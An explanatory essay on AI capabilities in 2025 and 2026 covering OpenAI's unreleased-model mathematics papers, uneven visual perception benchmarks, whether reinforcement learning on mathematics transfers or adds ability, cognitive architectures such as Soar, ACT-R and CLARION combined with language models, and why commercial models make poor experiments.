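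In October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service.

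The single prompt left little room for people to steer the work or for a team of agents to divide it, so the network must have supplied most of the ideas. Mathematics is only one field, but the model could work from each problem as written, whereas AlphaZero's developers had to encode the rules of each game.

### Unevenness

A model that solves open problems in mathematics may still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one question, the model sees a picture of mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the models had to answer without tools.

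The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it reliably ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Random errors would explain part of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But errors compound in the same way when a user automates a job with hundreds of steps.

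Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Even so, the failures cluster in one kind of ability.

Language models' visual abilities are uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities, such as counting and tracking objects. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, but the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max led in five others, and Astra trailed it in colour perception. Before Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models tested failed on the same 16% of the items in all three attempts.

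Similar gaps appear in professional work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents do the company's own research tasks. According to Udinmwen's summary of the results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs a model after training. Competence at one kind of task therefore does not guarantee competence at another, even within the everyday work of one AI laboratory.

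Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the same data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what models do in practice. He found that time horizons at 80% reliability, which others had estimated from the models' general benchmark scores, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work. For Google, the ratio was 41. We should expect some gap, because real projects have less clear instructions than test questions and their results are harder to check. But a factor of 33 is very large, and it is evidence against treating a time horizon as the length of job one could give a model at work.

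### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

If reinforcement learning on mathematics also made a model better at law or medicine, developers would need graders in only a few fields and the single-algorithm claim would be much stronger. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere.

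To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions, while others learned by reinforcement learning from whether their answers were right. Reinforcement learning improved performance outside mathematics too, but imitation often made the model worse at general tasks. Imitation also shifted the model's internal representations further from the original. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, so it changes the weights less than training the model to copy another style does. This is another example of the interference problem, which the choice of learning method seems to have reduced here.

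Recent progress in commercial models suggests that transfer has limits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models had no external tools, although the comparison had only about a year of earlier data.

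METR has also looked for progress in work that needs judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If reasoning skills learned from mathematics carried over fully, the models would probably have done better at both tasks. But there is no matching group of models trained without mathematics, so the results do not show how much that training helped.

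### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the original pretrained models caught up and then solved more problems when given many.

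Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to solve one problem on a single attempt while leaving it unable to solve another. If a pretrained model solves a certain problem 2% of the time, it will usually fail on one attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%. Reinforcement learning might raise the 2% to 60%, a great improvement for anyone who asks only once. But if it also makes the model stop trying an unusual approach that another problem needs, the model can no longer solve that problem, however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

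*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion after training a small model for much longer, on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. After training, the model solved some problems that it had previously failed in every attempt. It improved most where it had been weakest. Both studies may be right, since short training on familiar kinds of problem is less likely to produce new abilities.

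*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a Qwen model at random, regardless of whether its answers were right, raised its score on a set of mathematics problems by 21 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families. Shao and colleagues suggest that they amplified a tendency Qwen had acquired in pretraining to reason by writing out program code.

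Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: Qwen had probably seen the same set of problems in pretraining. When given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved its performance. Many studies of reinforcement learning used Qwen models and this set of problems, so some of the gains they reported may have come from recall.

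It is also unclear what it means for reinforcement learning to "add" ability. A pretrained model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a proof of every provable theorem. Its ability therefore has to be judged by what it can write in a practical number of attempts. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the proof in 36% of attempts. Training would then make the proof achievable in practice, even though the model could already do each step.

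Reinforcement learning therefore explains much of the long, reliable reasoning behind results like OpenAI's, but the range of subjects a model can reason about comes mainly from pretraining. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned everything beyond the rules of the game from reward. The reliance on pretraining also differs from the idea in *Reward is enough* that trial and error could produce general intelligence by itself.

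### Cognitive architectures around language models

Developers who wanted language models to carry out long tasks had to decide what information the program around the model should store and how it should choose its next action. Builders of cognitive architectures had worked on these questions for decades. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Sumers, Yao and colleagues, used that work to propose CoALA, a framework for describing agents built on language models.

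Language models are similar to production systems such as Soar. A production rule can replace one string of symbols with another, and a language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a string. Both need a surrounding system to determine when to use them and what to do with the result.

CoALA gives an agent a working memory for the current situation and up to three kinds of long-term memory. For an agent that books business trips, episodic memory might record what happened on the last trip, and semantic memory might hold the fact that the traveller dislikes early flights. Procedural memory consists of the language model's weights and the agent's code. The agent can act on the outside world, for example by buying a ticket, or on itself, by retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing something new. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries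 it out.

CoALA's decision cycle closely resembles Soar's, but its parts are much less strictly defined. Soar has a fixed decision procedure and rules that can be inspected, while a CoALA agent may use the language model to propose, evaluate and select actions, each by producing text. CoALA is most useful as a common vocabulary that helps researchers see, for example, that one agent has no episodic memory and another cannot learn new procedures. It makes few predictions that an experiment could refute, so the fact that many agents fit it is weak evidence that minds need the parts it describes.

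Laird, Wray and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, reverse the arrangement by making the transformer one component of Soar. They point out that a language model doesn't retain its adaptation to a prompt, and they find it odd to call this learning. Their transformer would be a new long-term memory that learns from the agent's own experience. It would take the contents of Soar's working memory as input and learn to predict how they change next, as a language model learns to predict the next token. Its predictions would go into a separate part of working memory, where Soar's rules could use them to plan or to detect unusual events.

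The proposal also keeps episodic memory, because generalising is different from remembering. An agent that has promised to deliver a parcel on Tuesday needs a record of that promise, which a prediction of the sort of promises it usually makes cannot replace.

One obstacle is that transformers take in sequences, while Soar's working memory is a network of linked symbols in which many things can change at once. Learning continuously might also cause catastrophic forgetting, and one robot's experience may be too little data. As a fallback, Laird and colleagues imagine a robot that works for eight hours a day and retrains its transformer while inactive by replaying its episodic memories, rather like sleep. All of this was still at the planning stage in 2023.

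Thomson and Bastian note in *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models* that models in the style of ACT-R can learn from very few examples. One learned to recognise nine types of attack on a computer network from as few as one example of each, plus nine of normal traffic, and did about as well as standard machine-learning methods. The full training set had 175,000 examples. These models slow down as they store more examples, so Thomson and Bastian suggest using a language model as the store of knowledge. They also hope that a cognitive model could catch a language model's false statements, but call this mostly speculation.

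Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) tried a closer combination in *Cognitive LLMs*. They converted the decisions of an ACT-R model of a manufacturing task into numbers that a neural network can use, and trained a language model on them to make its choices more like a person's.

CLARION, an architecture developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, separates implicit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, from explicit rules that a person can state. *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a hybrid based on this division, with a language model supplying the implicit knowledge. The system extracts explicit rules from the model's output and uses them to write better prompts. Sun (2024) argues for a similar division in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs? Or Vice Versa?*,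 and adds that cognitive architectures need an overhaul to account for modern AI.

### Temporary aids or missing parts?

These additions may be a sign that one network is not enough, or they may be temporary aids that developers will remove once the network works well without them.

The search program in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) is a clear example of an aid that became less necessary. Yao, Yu and colleagues wrote it to make GPT-4 propose partial solutions to a puzzle, evaluate them and abandon the bad ones. Each puzzle was to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 74% with the search program. Two years later, DeepSeek's model had learned in training to do part of the program's job itself, and it went back over its own reasoning within a single answer, with no search program around it.

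Memory has been harder to improve. A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so anything it needs to remember about a user has to be stored in a file. Retraining the weights after every conversation would be expensive and, as SIMA 2's losses in science and mathematics suggest, could damage other skills. The problem comes from how the networks learn. A larger network of the same kind might forget less, but it would still need a way to store an event after one exposure, which in the brain appears to be the role of the hippocampus.

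*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested four models on visual puzzles with and without an agent loop, software that lets a model take many steps before it answers. On 387 tasks, the loop reduced misidentified objects from 181 to 147 and mistakes about size or distance from 137 to 105. But it made almost no difference to how often models mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space (102 cases without the loop and 101 with it). More chances to look evidently help when a model has overlooked something, but not when it misreads what it sees, and correcting that kind of mistake would require a better network.

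Some additions, such as external tools, do not turn a single network into a hybrid system, just as a person who uses a calculator, notebook or search engine still has one mind. The same can be true of teams of agents. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If these all run the same weights, the team is still one trained network, used many times with different inputs. A team of networks each trained for a different job would be closer to the hybrid approach.

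Testing each generation of models with and without a given part would be the most direct way to decide between the two interpretations. The part should matter less as models improve if it is an aid, but should continue to matter if it supplies something the models lack. Current evidence favours treating search and planning as aids and long-term memory as a missing part. A network inside a permanent memory system would fit both the one-trained-network and the one-fixed-architecture readings.

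### What products cannot show

Commercial models are too useful as evidence to ignore, but they are poor experiments because companies seldom disclose in detail what they trained them on. When Fable 5.2 controls a simulated robot well, the skill may have transferred from other tasks, or Anthropic may have trained the model on thousands of similar robots. The learning would be more general in the first case, but the score is the same in both.

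Giving outside evaluators access helps only in part. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and was free to share its main conclusions. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

Test questions can also end up in the training data, as seems to have happened with Qwen. Kelly and colleagues guard against this by publishing only about a fifth of their questions. Open problems in mathematics are a stronger safeguard because they have no published solutions for a model to memorise.

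The lack of a control condition is harder to fix. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index, but the cause could be more pretraining, better graders, longer reasoning or greater skill with tools. Separating these would require training several models that differ in only one respect, as Reed and colleagues did when they taught Gato new tasks after different kinds of earlier training. Each such comparison would be extremely expensive with models as large as the leading ones. Researchers therefore use much smaller open models, like the 14-billion-parameter Qwen that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics, and have to guess how far the results apply to the models people use.
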